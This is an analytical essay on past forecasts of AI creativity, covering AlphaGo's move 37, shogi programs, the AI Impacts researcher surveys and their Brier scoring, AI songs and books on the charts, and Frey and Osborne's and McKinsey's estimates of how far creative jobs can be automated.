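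AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves, so a defender of the tacit-knowledge argument could say that it still depended on knowledge the experts had not put into words. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017, did not need that knowledge because it learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat an older version of AlphaGo by 100 games to zero, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017).

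Whether AlphaGo had intuition is a separate question, and harder to answer than it was for Deep Blue. DeepMind's researchers talked as if it did. Hassabis said that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel", and in *Game over* (Le Roux, 2016) his colleague David Silver described AlphaGo's search as "something more akin to imagination". "Imagination" overstates what the search does, which is play out games, but "intuition" is easier to defend. The value network judges a position at once and cannot give reasons, which is what "intuition" ordinarily means, apart from any feeling that goes with it. The policy network fits Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition.

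The people who said that Go needed something like intuition were therefore arguably right, but they were wrong about how long it would take to build. ChessBase was wrong to expect brute force to succeed first.

### Shogi

Shogi, or Japanese chess, lets players put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which gives a program far more moves to consider than in chess. When a Japanese group wrote the first shogi program in 1974, the game seemed so complex that programs were predicted to take about 50 years to reach 1-dan amateur level. By 1995 a professional player, Hiroyuki Iida, judged that the best programs were already a strong 1-dan, nearly thirty years earlier than predicted.

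In 1996 the Shogi Yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat one of them. Their replies are mostly quoted second-hand, so the details may be inaccurate. In most Japanese accounts, Kunio Yonenaga said never, Toshiyuki Moriuchi said 2010, and Yoshiharu Habu, who held all seven major titles that year, said 2015.

The actual dates depend on who counts as a professional. Most of the dates below come from a talk by the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara (2015), *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the world?").

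| Date | Who lost to a program |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional |
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, by then retired |
| March 2013 | A 4-dan named Sato, the first active male professional to lose |
| April and May 2017 | The reigning Meijin, holder of one of the top titles |

Moriuchi's forecast was exactly right if Shimizu's defeat counts. If only defeats of active male professionals count, Habu's forecast was two years too late. Yonenaga's own defeat disproved his forecast.

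The Japan Shogi Association also made such forecasts harder to test. In October 2005 it banned its members from playing computers without permission, a month after a program called TACOS had reached a winning position against a 5-dan professional before losing. Matsubara worried in 2015 that the top players might never play a proper match, and that programs would overtake them without anyone seeing it. Such a match took place two years later, when the Meijin lost to a program in games with five hours of thinking time. Kazuki Kimura, in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on AI"), considered that long enough for a human to play at full strength.

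Shogi programs succeeded with methods unlike AlphaGo's. They used alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had, but their developers used machine learning on human games to tune how the programs scored positions. By 2015, according to Matsubara, the scoring function had tens or hundreds of millions of elements, compared with about 120 in Deep Thought's.

### Move 37 and the question of creativity

Some people doubted that a program trained on human games could do anything original. The best-known counterexample is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players usually avoid this so early in the game because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side, and some commentators first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later said its network had estimated the chance of a human playing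 there at about one in ten thousand.

Hassabis calls the move "a single creative play". Lee, who had no stake in promoting AlphaGo, said afterwards that he had thought it merely calculated probabilities, but that the move had changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative.

They have a good case by psychology's standard definition. The move was new, or at least very unusual, and it seems to have been useful, though winning a game does not prove that any one move in it was good. In Boden's terms it was exploratory creativity, since AlphaGo found something unexpected within the existing rules of Go. The long odds may not add anything to the case. DeepMind gave the same figure of one in ten thousand for the brilliant move with which Lee won the fourth game, which shows only that both moves were surprising.

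Move 37 is a poor example of machine intuition. The part of AlphaGo most like a player's feel for the game was the network trained on human moves, which rated the move extremely unlikely. AlphaGo chose it because looking ahead showed it to be better than that rating suggested.

Sceptics focus on how AlphaGo came up with move 37. Melanie Mitchell objects that it needed millions of examples and could play nothing but Go. That is a good reason to deny that AlphaGo had general intelligence, but not to deny that the move was creative, since plenty of creative people are good at only one thing. Fifteen of AlphaGo's developers, only a fraction of those involved, came on stage after the match, and the reporter who had interviewed Hut wrote in the article reprinted by Deccan Herald that Lee "was playing against an army". If a creative process needs an agent who deserves the credit, perhaps the developers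 were the creative ones, though none of them chose the move or could have found it.

Another common objection is that the move was only the output of a calculation. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website suggests why this tells us little. Knowing how AlphaGo computes does not help anyone predict its moves better than assuming it will play whatever leads to a win. Anyone who could spot a consistent difference between its moves and winning moves would have found a weakness in its play. Its moves therefore have no "mechanical" style for a critic to point to. When Manning replayed the Fan Hui games, he said he could not tell which player was the computer. This was not a proper blind evaluation, since he knew one of them was a computer, but older programs had been recognizable because they would suddenly play badly.

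Shogi has a less famous but possibly stronger example. In the fifth game of the 2013 Meijin title match, the Meijin played a new move he had copied from the program Ponanza. His willingness to use it with his title at stake is better evidence of the move's value than a commentator's amazement. In 2015, before AlphaGo had played a professional, Matsubara cited the move as proof that computers can be creative even when they learn from human games.

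He then inferred that a computer should be able to write a novel. That does not follow, because a shogi program can test a new move by playing on and seeing who wins, whereas a novel has no such result to judge it by.

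## Surveys of AI researchers: hit songs and bestselling novels

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2049. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) published that date along with many others. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world that year.

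Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has run it three more times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 editions. The fourth edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Every edition includes a question about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

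| Survey | Responses | 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 2042 |

The respondents had all recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They know the technology but may lack expertise in forecasting and in the non-technical factors that affect progress, as Grace and colleagues admit. For hit songs and bestsellers, those factors include the music and publishing businesses.

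### The questions

Three of the tasks on AI Impacts' list are creative in the ordinary sense, and their wording has barely changed since 2016:

- **Top 40 song.** "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40." The system has to output the complete song as an audio file.
- **Named-artist song.** "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist". The example is a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift.
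- **Bestseller.** Write fiction, of novel or short-story length, that is "good enough" to get onto the New York Times best-seller list.

AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate when each task will be feasible. It counts a task as feasible if a lab with top-level resources could get AI to do it within a year, and tells the researchers to ignore whether any lab would want to.

The question doesn't name a chart, but "US Top 40" probably means the first 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales. The question also doesn't specify how much a person may help. Some tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023, such as fine-tuning a language model, require the system to work "without more input from humans". The three creative tasks have no such condition, so one researcher might be imagining a system working alone while another imagines a novelist picking the best of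 fifty drafts.

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways. Half of the researchers estimate in how many years a task will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimate how likely it is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years version). The wording affects the answers, though logically it shouldn't. In 2016 the median researcher in the first group gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a Top 40 song within ten years. The median in the second group was 27.5%.

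*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two versions for ten tasks. The fixed-years version gave later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three, and earlier dates for two, including the named-artist song.

Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts now affects their scores. The first group's 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AI could produce a Top 40 song by then. The second group's 27.5% has a score of 0.53 if AI could and 0.08 if it could not. How good these researchers look as forecasters therefore depends partly on which form of the question they happened to get.

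### How AI Impacts combines the answers

1. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to the three points. This is a smooth curve, with two adjustable numbers, that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%.
3. It averages the heights of all the curves, year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is researcher i's probability that the task is feasible within t years, the combined forecast is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
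4. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This date may not match any researcher's opinion. If one researcher gives AI an 80% chance of being able to do a task by 2040 and another gives it 20%, the combined forecast is 50% by 2040, though neither researcher thinks the chance is 50%.

The curve also starts at zero, so a task that AI can already do still gets a date slightly in the future. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in 2023, whether or not it thought AI had achieved them. Because the curve climbs towards 100%, it can't naturally represent the view that something will never happen. In 2023 AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls.

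### A median date is not a deadline

A 50% chance by 2049 includes the chance that it happens earlier, so this is not a forecast that AI will lack the ability for a set number of years. Neither an AI novel making the bestseller list in 2035 nor the lack of one by 2055 would refute it.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the spread of individual answers to the 2016 questions. The table shows the median number of years, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets.

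| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song (20 people) | 5 (1–30) | 10 (2–50) | 20 (3–100) |
| Bestseller (15 people) | 10 (3–30) | 30 (10–90) | 50 (15–190) |

The 10% column contains the closest thing to fixed-term forecasts. The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of being able to write a bestseller within ten years, and so was 90% confident that it would still be unable to in 2026. The most sceptical researcher was 90% confident that it would still be unable to in 2046. Someone who thinks AI will lack creativity for decades could fairly cite that researcher, but not the survey as a whole.

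The simplification began in the paper's own abstract, which states that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans" in several activities, including writing a bestselling book "by 2049". The abstract doesn't mention the 50% probability until the next sentence, which is about all human tasks and jobs. It also makes the task sound harder, because outperforming humans suggests beating the books on the best-seller list, while a novel good enough for the list only has to match some of them. Anyone who writes a headline from that sentence will probably tell readers that AI can't write a bestseller until 2049, which few of the researchers would have said.

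### How the dates moved

Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates for the creative tasks on a chart without giving the figures. The 2023 dates below are therefore upper limits, which follow from an earlier version of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). That version reports at least a 50% chance of an AI-made song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. It also lists the six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, and the list includes neither the Top 40 song nor the bestseller.

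| Milestone | 2016: years to a 50% chance | 2016: answers | 2023: 50% date | 2023: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 11.4 (about 2027) | 38 | 2033 or earlier | about 250 |
| Named-artist song | 10.8 (about 2027) | 41 | 2028 or earlier | about 250 |
| Bestseller | 33 (2049) | 27 | 2033 or earlier | about 250 |

The forecast date for an AI-written bestseller moved at least sixteen years closer between 2016 and 2023. It had apparently fallen to the 2030s by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, since the axis on the chart of nearer milestones is marked only from 2025 to 2035. Between the second and third surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the bestseller still seems to have moved further than any other repeated task on that chart. The general date, for machines doing everything better and more cheaply, moved by only a year between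 2016 and 2022, so researchers apparently changed their minds about writing well before they changed their minds about AI as a whole.

Part of the shift could be noise. Only 27 people answered the bestseller question in 2016, and their answers varied widely. In that survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a date for the general question 44 years earlier than those who had been undergraduates in North America, so a few more people from either group could have moved the bestseller date by years. A change in who took part in 2023 is a less likely explanation. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original venues and the added ones differed by only about 0.4 years on the bestseller question.

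The forecast date for an AI-written Top 40 song probably moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 moved later and three moved earlier. Those three were most likely the bestseller, the Putnam mathematics competition and publishable mathematical theorems, which had the most distant dates in 2016 and moved much closer. Judged by the later forecasts, researchers in 2016 probably expected an AI hit song too soon and an AI bestseller too late.

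The general date in the 2024 survey moved five years earlier, but this doesn't show that the creative dates moved by the same amount, since the two had diverged once before. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Those researchers are the most likely to know what the best-resourced labs could do in a year.

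In 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media was the fifth most common category, with 39 answers, while computer and mathematical work came first, with 91. Computer and mathematical work may have ranked first because the researchers were thinking of their own jobs.

### Songs on the charts

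AI music has reached Billboard charts, though mostly small ones. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated country act called Breaking Rust, topped Country Digital Song Sales, which counts paid downloads of country songs. Few people still buy downloads, so roughly 3,000 sales in a week were enough for first place.

Xania Monet's success that autumn is better evidence. Her song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Adult R&B Airplay, a chart based on radio plays, so radio stations had judged that their listeners would at least tolerate it. Monet is a fictional singer. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and generates the music and voice with a program called Suno. Suno outputs a complete song as an audio file, as AI Impacts requires, but a person wrote the words. Neither song was on the Hot 100 at the time.

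The Beatles' "Now and Then", which was made with the help of AI, had already reached number seven on the Hot 100 in November 2023. Engineers had used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old demo tape. AI did not compose the song, but a scorer who asked only whether AI had helped to make a Top 40 song would have to count it. This is a good reason to state in advance how much human work is allowed.

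The best-known song to nearly meet the named-artist milestone was "Heart on My Sleeve", released in April 2023. It sounded like a duet between Drake and the Weeknd and spread widely before streaming services took it down. An anonymous songwriter had written and sung it, then used AI to change his voice into theirs. The AI did the impersonation, which is arguably the core of the task, but it didn't compose the song.

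### Books on the list

Novels have no similar set of smaller charts, so there is less to observe before an AI-generated book becomes a bestseller. In July 2022, Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts of future events, opened a question about when an AI-generated book would first appear on the New York Times list (*When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times*, 2022). The question was still open in October 2025, which implies that no book had been recognised as meeting it. By then 99 forecasters had taken part, and their combined estimate was 25 October 2029.

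A related question, about whether a book by a language model would make the list before 2030, stood at 52%. This almost exactly matches the median date of late October 2029, which implies slightly more than a 50% chance by the end of that year. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 25% chance that by 2050 AI would be the main author of at least a quarter of the number-one fiction bestsellers.

The Metaculus date is twenty years earlier than the one from the 2016 survey, and the difference in wording makes the gap larger than it looks. AI Impacts asked when a bestseller would be feasible. Metaculus asks when one will actually be on the list, which can only happen later because it also requires a publisher, buyers and an author willing to disclose how the book was written. The Metaculus forecasters had nine more years of evidence, so the comparison shows how far opinion has moved but is little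 evidence of which group forecasts better.

The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is 52%, so its Brier score will be 0.23 if such a book appears and 0.27 if it does not. Either result would be weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

In March 2023 AI Impacts published an attempt by Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, to score the survey's short-range forecasts. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the other version was still three years away. His method was as follows:

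1. He took the median answers for each of the 32 tasks. For a Top 40 song, these were 10% after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20.
2. About six and a half years had passed since the survey. He subtracted a year, because "feasible" means that a lab could do the task within a year, and looked up the forecast for 5.5 years.
3. If 5.5 years fell between two answers, he rounded down to the lower probability, which for the Top 40 song is 10%. If the first answer was still in the future, he used 10% anyway.
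4. He judged whether anyone had publicly achieved the task by February 2023, and calculated the Brier score.

Levermore found that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers had expected about nine. Their average Brier score was 0.21. He first published a score of 0.19, then corrected it after changing his mind about two tasks.

Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored with different forecasts. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.27, and if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gave a score of 0.31. He concluded that the researchers "did a fairly good job" and had some idea which areas would progress fastest. AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games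 and robotics.

That conclusion is somewhat generous. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 29% chance would also have predicted about nine successes. With ten actual successes, that forecaster would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the researchers. The researchers were right about how many tasks AI would achieve, but on this evidence, their opinions about which tasks it would achieve added almost nothing. As Levermore points out, his rounding counts against them, so a more precise method might give them a better score.

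The creative forecasts scored best. Levermore judged that AI had achieved none of the three creative tasks by February 2023. Under his method, each gets a 10% forecast, and so a Brier score of 0.01. How accurate the whole survey looks depends heavily on a few judgements like these. If he was wrong about one of the songs, its score would jump to 0.81 and the average for all 32 tasks would rise from 0.21 to about 0.235. If he was wrong about both songs, the average would be 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for every task.

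### What the charts can't record

Levermore knew that his test was stricter than the question, because many feasible things are never done and labs may keep some of their achievements private. He wrote that he was probably undercounting, and did not try to correct for it.

The undercounting is probably worse for creative tasks than for most others. A lab has good reason to announce a system that beats the best StarCraft players, but it also has good legal reasons to keep quiet about one that can produce a convincing new Taylor Swift song. The researchers had been told to ignore such legal reasons.

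Sales are a further problem because they depend on much more than the work. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a crime novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardback copies in its first three months. Then a newspaper revealed who had written it, and it became a bestseller within days. The text had not changed, so either it was good enough to be a bestseller from the start or it needed Rowling's name. Similarly, if an AI novel from an unknown author failed to sell, that would be weak evidence that AI can't write a bestseller, since nearly all human novels fail in the same way.

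A success can also go unnoticed because nobody discloses it. A novelist who let a language model write most of a bestseller would have little reason to say so, and the Metaculus question would stay open, again making AI look less capable than it is. The opposite error is possible but easier to spot. A famous person could sell their fans a dull AI-written book under their own name, or people could buy a song out of curiosity because a machine had made it. Such a work would reach the chart without being good enough to get there on merit.

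The named-artist song avoids most of these problems because its definition includes a test. Researchers could play experienced listeners a mixture of real and generated songs, without labels, and count how often they guess correctly which are which. This needs no record company, marketing budget or chart. Researchers have run similar comparisons between AI-written and human fiction, but those measure which text readers prefer, which doesn't show that either would make the best-seller list.

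The radio chart is probably the most informative evidence on the Top 40 song. One poet with a commercial program got an AI-generated recording onto national radio. A leading lab with a year to work on it, and freedom to disregard legal concerns, could very likely have produced something good enough for the Top 40. If so, the 2016 researchers' date of about 2027 was slightly too late, and the even later dates in subsequent surveys were further off. But this argument counts a song that is good enough for the Top 40, whether or not it gets there. One could reasonably require that the song actually reach the Top 40 and that the machine write the lyrics, and Monet's song meets neither condition.

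## Labour studies: creative work as safe from automation

While the AI Impacts surveys asked when machines could do particular tasks, labour economists have asked which whole jobs machines could take over, and they have often put creative jobs among the safest. The best-known estimates come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford engineer Michael Osborne. They classed 47% of US jobs as at high risk of computerisation, meaning that computer-controlled equipment could replace the workers. They put the probability at only 3.8% for writers and authors and 4.2% for fine artists, a group that includes illustrators.

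In slides about this work, Osborne asked what humans would still be good for if machines could drive, serve customers and look through data. His answer was creativity, social intelligence and manipulation, by which he meant handling objects in unpredictable surroundings.

### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs, from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor runs. It rates how much of each skill a job requires, based largely on surveys of people who do the job.
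2. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. They chose the ones they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought that existing technology, given enough data, could do all of its tasks.
3. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that engineers could not yet automate. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Four ratings, such as persuasion and negotiation, stood for social intelligence, and three, such as finger dexterity, for perception and manipulation.
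4. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. It gives each occupation a score f based on its nine ratings, and converts the score into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, but the ratings can interact, so that one skill may matter only when another is high.
5. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, so that it could correct labels that did not fit the general pattern. They called anything above 70% high risk and anything below 30% low risk.

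The corrections could be large. Frey and Osborne had labelled both waiters and economists as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of automation and economists 43%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that their labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but they acknowledged that nobody can judge whether a label is right until the occupation has been computerised.

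The figures for creative jobs are mostly extrapolation. Among artists, designers and writers, Frey and Osborne labelled only two occupations by hand: fashion designers (not automatable) and technical writers (automatable). A classifier estimated the probabilities for novelists, illustrators, graphic designers and translators from the ratings of those occupations. The average originality rating was 51 out of 100 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones. But the people who chose the labels already believed that original work was hard to automate, so the classifier was bound to learn something like that from their labels.

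### Ten years or twenty

Frey and Osborne wrote that occupations involving creative intelligence were "unlikely to be substituted by computer capital over the next decade or two". That period ends between September 2023 and September 2033. Reporters tended to use the later date. Fortune (2015), for example, reported that 47% of US jobs could be automated by 2033.

The paper itself describes the 47% as potentially automatable over an "unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and Frey and Osborne declined to predict how long any bottleneck would last, so the percentages may not be forecasts with a deadline. Two years later, however, they co-wrote a report that gives the work of cinema projectionists a 97% probability of automation "over the next decade or two". It seems fair to hold them to that timeframe for other jobs.

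On that reading, each occupation gets one of two Brier scores when the deadline arrives.

| Occupation | Probability of full automation | Score if fully automated | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 0.925 | 0.001 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | 0.843 | 0.007 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.384 | 0.144 |
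| Technical writers | 89% | 0.012 | 0.792 |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 0.004 | 0.884 |

The forecast about creative work came true if its deadline was ten years, because in September 2023 people still worked as writers and illustrators and no machine could do everything they did. With a twenty-year deadline, it remains pending until 2033.

The ten-year result is weak evidence that creativity protected these jobs, because accountants and technical writers were also still at work in 2023. The forecasts for the six occupations in the table would have an average Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, while giving all six a 4% chance of automation would have scored 0.002. Six occupations are not a representative sample, and a ten-year deadline is harsh on forecasts that allowed for twenty. Even so, a low probability would have scored well for almost any occupation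 over ten years, creative or not.

This is largely because Frey and Osborne's probabilities are for an occupation being fully automated. They say explicitly that the probabilities do not capture machines taking over some tasks and freeing workers to do others. An illustrator who loses half her commissions to image generators still counts as not automated, as does a novelist who lets a language model write every first draft.

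### Why creativity counted as a bottleneck

Frey and Osborne's argument, which they took from Margaret Boden, is easier to check than their numbers. They accepted that programs such as AARON and EMI could already produce novelty. They thought the main obstacle was stating our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Values also change over time and differ between cultures, so even if a programmer managed it, people would still disagree about whether the computer seemed creative.

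This is the same tacit-knowledge argument made about Go, and it has the same weakness. Language models and image generators learn what people like from examples of human work and from human ratings.

Early in their paper, Frey and Osborne give an example of this kind of argument failing. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, but six years later Google announced that it had several self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that enough data could make almost any task automatable unless it involved one of their bottlenecks, but they did not consider that enough data might remove the creative bottleneck too. They did qualify their forecast, calling the automation of creative jobs unlikely only "in the absence of engineering solutions".

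Their point about disagreement has held up better. People still argue about whether machines are creative, but that offers workers little protection, because a magazine editor who needs a picture for an article only has to like it herself.

### Creativity vs. Robots

*Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015), written for the British innovation charity Nesta, reused the 2013 automation probabilities for the US and similar ones for Britain instead of making a new forecast. It added a second classifier to estimate how likely each occupation was to be creative.

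They defined creativity as "the use of imagination or original ideas to create something", and trained the classifier on 120 occupations. They took 59 creative occupations from the British government's official list, translated into American job categories, and chose 61 non-creative ones themselves. The classifier rated 21% of American workers and 24% of British workers as highly creative, meaning that their occupation had at least a 70% probability of being creative. This group includes civil engineers and public relations professionals as well as musicians.

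Of these highly creative workers, 86% in the US and 87% in Britain had low or no risk of automation, and the rest were not at high risk. Across the whole British workforce, 40% had a low risk, according to About Manchester.

Bakhshi and colleagues say this strongly confirms the intuition that creative jobs are more "future-proof", but it confirms much less because the two classifiers share some of their evidence. The first treated originality and fine arts as obstacles to automation, and the second used O\*NET ratings, including those two, to decide which jobs were creative. An occupation with a high originality rating would therefore tend to be classed as both creative and safe, whatever machines could do. The overlap is only partial, since the first classifier also used social and manual skills, but the result restates the 2013 assumption more than it tests it.

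How safe creative work appears also depends on what counts as creative. In a blog post, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne reported that the 30 occupations on the British government's list had an average automation probability of 29%, just inside the low-risk range. Some of that may come from matching British job categories to American ones. The British list includes smiths and forge workers, presumably as craftspeople, but the nearest American category is people who operate forging machines, and Frey and Osborne gave them a 93% probability.

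In a companion paper, *The Creative Economy and the Future of Employment*, Bakhshi and Windsor (2015) used the finding to make the policy case that Britain needed a million new creative jobs by 2030. Britain had about 1.8 million creative jobs at the time.

Bakhshi and colleagues expected computers to change creative work by making creative people more productive rather than by replacing them, and pointed out that many musicians already composed with synthesizers and computers. They also warned that jobs people consider creative today may not be considered creative tomorrow. This caveat makes the forecast harder to refute, because if a machine took over a creative job, one could say that the job had stopped being creative.

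### How McKinsey's dates moved

In a 2017 report, which Balslev quotes in *Creative resistance*, the consulting firm McKinsey named creativity, along with social and emotional capabilities, as the skills most resistant to competition from machines. The same year, it began publishing estimates of when technology would match people at various capabilities. It revised them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in *The economic potential of generative AI*.

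The estimates rest on expert judgement and a chain of assumptions:

1. Experts estimate when technology will match the median person at a capability, and when it will reach the top quarter of people. McKinsey turns their answers into an early and a late scenario.
2. McKinsey estimates from this when machines could do each of more than 2,100 work activities, which together make up about 850 occupations.
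3. It adds the time needed to turn a capability into a working product, waits until the product costs less than human labour, and then allows for the product to spread through the economy.

| Estimate | Before generative AI | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest year technology might match the median person at understanding natural language | 2027 | 2023 |
| Share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate | About 50% | 60–70% |
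| Potential to automate managing people and developing talent | 16% | 49% |
| When half of current work will be automated | 2035–2070 (midpoint about 2053) | 2030–2060 (midpoint 2045) |

The first row is about language rather than creativity, but language is the skill that writers and translators sell. It is also close to a fixed-term forecast. In 2017, McKinsey's experts named 2027 as the earliest plausible year for machines to match the median person, which implied that machines would fall short for another ten years. The firm later estimated that machines might have caught up after six. That estimate was a revised opinion, not a test result, so a sceptic could reasonably refuse to count it as a refutation.

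The gap between the experts' early and late scenarios also narrowed in 2023. McKinsey takes this as a sign of greater confidence. The timing is odd because the experts had just found that their previous range started too late.

Frey and Osborne had predicted that computers would mainly replace low-paid, low-skilled workers in the near future. In its revision, McKinsey instead expected generative AI to have more impact on knowledge work in better-paid occupations with higher educational requirements, and much less on physical work. Its estimate of how far machines could take over the application of expertise rose by 34 percentage points.

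Even so, the claim about creativity persisted. In its 2023 report, McKinsey said generative AI could write text, compose music and make digital art. Yet Fortune (2025) described the firm's 2025 report on automation as finding that skills such as design thinking and negotiation "will remain uniquely human" because they require empathy, creativity and an understanding of context. The forecast has no deadline, and "design thinking" is so vague that the claim would be hard to refute.

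### Can do, does, and job loss

Reports about these studies mix up three claims: that AI can do a task, that people use AI to do it, and that the job disappears. Frey and Osborne were estimating the first, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". McKinsey's 2025 report *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours, and calls this technical potential, not a forecast. Reporting either estimate as lost jobs confuses the first claim with the third.

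The second claim can come true long after the first. Frey and Osborne give the example of William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589. Queen Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she thought the machine would make her subjects beggars, and opposition from the craft guilds eventually drove him out of Britain. Cost also matters. Mechanised cotton production took hold first in eighteenth-century Britain because wages there were high compared with the price of machines.

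Low pay protects creative workers from automation only when the machine is expensive. Bakhshi and colleagues report that British musicians earned an average of £16,796 a year and actors £5,091, compared with £49,128 for managers of IT specialists. But generating a picture or a page of text costs so little that even a badly paid illustrator or translator can't compete on price, and has to offer something the program doesn't.

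The Xania Monet song that reached American radio in 2025 shows that the first two claims can be true while the third remains uncertain. AI could produce the music and the voice, and Telisha Jones used it to do so. Whether anyone lost work depends on what she would have done without AI. If she would have hired a singer and a band, they lost a job. If she could not have afforded them, she would not have made the recording, and they lost nothing directly, though they now have one more competitor for airtime. Frey and Osborne's probabilities, 7.4% for musicians and singers and 1.5% for composers and music directors, do not distinguish between these cases.

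McKinsey gives the example of university literature teachers, who might start by editing assessments drafted by AI and later need to edit far less. Translators can similarly correct a machine's draft instead of starting from a blank page, so each page takes less of their time. If lower prices lead clients to order much more translation, translators may be as busy as before. Otherwise, there is less work to share out, and fees are likely to fall even if the number of translators stays the same.

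The same is true of illustrators and writers, many of whom are freelancers and have no single job to lose. Fees, the number of commissions and hours worked would show a change sooner than employment figures. Even these measures need to be compared with the same measures for similar workers who are less exposed to AI, because magazines and publishers also cut budgets for other reasons.

In 2033, writing and illustration may still not be fully automated, as Frey and Osborne predicted, but many writers and illustrators could be earning much less than they used to. In that case, readers who took "low risk" as career advice would have good reason to feel misled, though the rating was not a guarantee of income.

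## Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI will still lack creativity in 2041

Like the labour economists, Kai-Fu Lee linked his forecast about creativity to jobs, but he gave it a date. Lee is an AI researcher and former president of Google China who now runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and the company 01.AI. In 2021 he published *AI 2041* with the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Chen wrote stories set within the next twenty years, and Lee added a commentary on the technology in each. In his commentary on a story about mass unemployment, Lee lists creativity, empathy and dexterity as three capabilities that AI "will likely still struggle to master even in 2041" (Lee and Chen, 2021).

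His entry on creativity is only a few sentences long. He wrote that AI cannot create, conceptualize or plan strategically, and that it is great at optimizing for a narrow objective but can't choose its own goals, think across domains or apply common sense. These statements describe the AI of 2021, and only the sentence that introduces the list is about 2041. Lee hedged that sentence twice, with "likely" because he may be wrong, and with "struggle to master", which is compatible with AI being creative some of the time.

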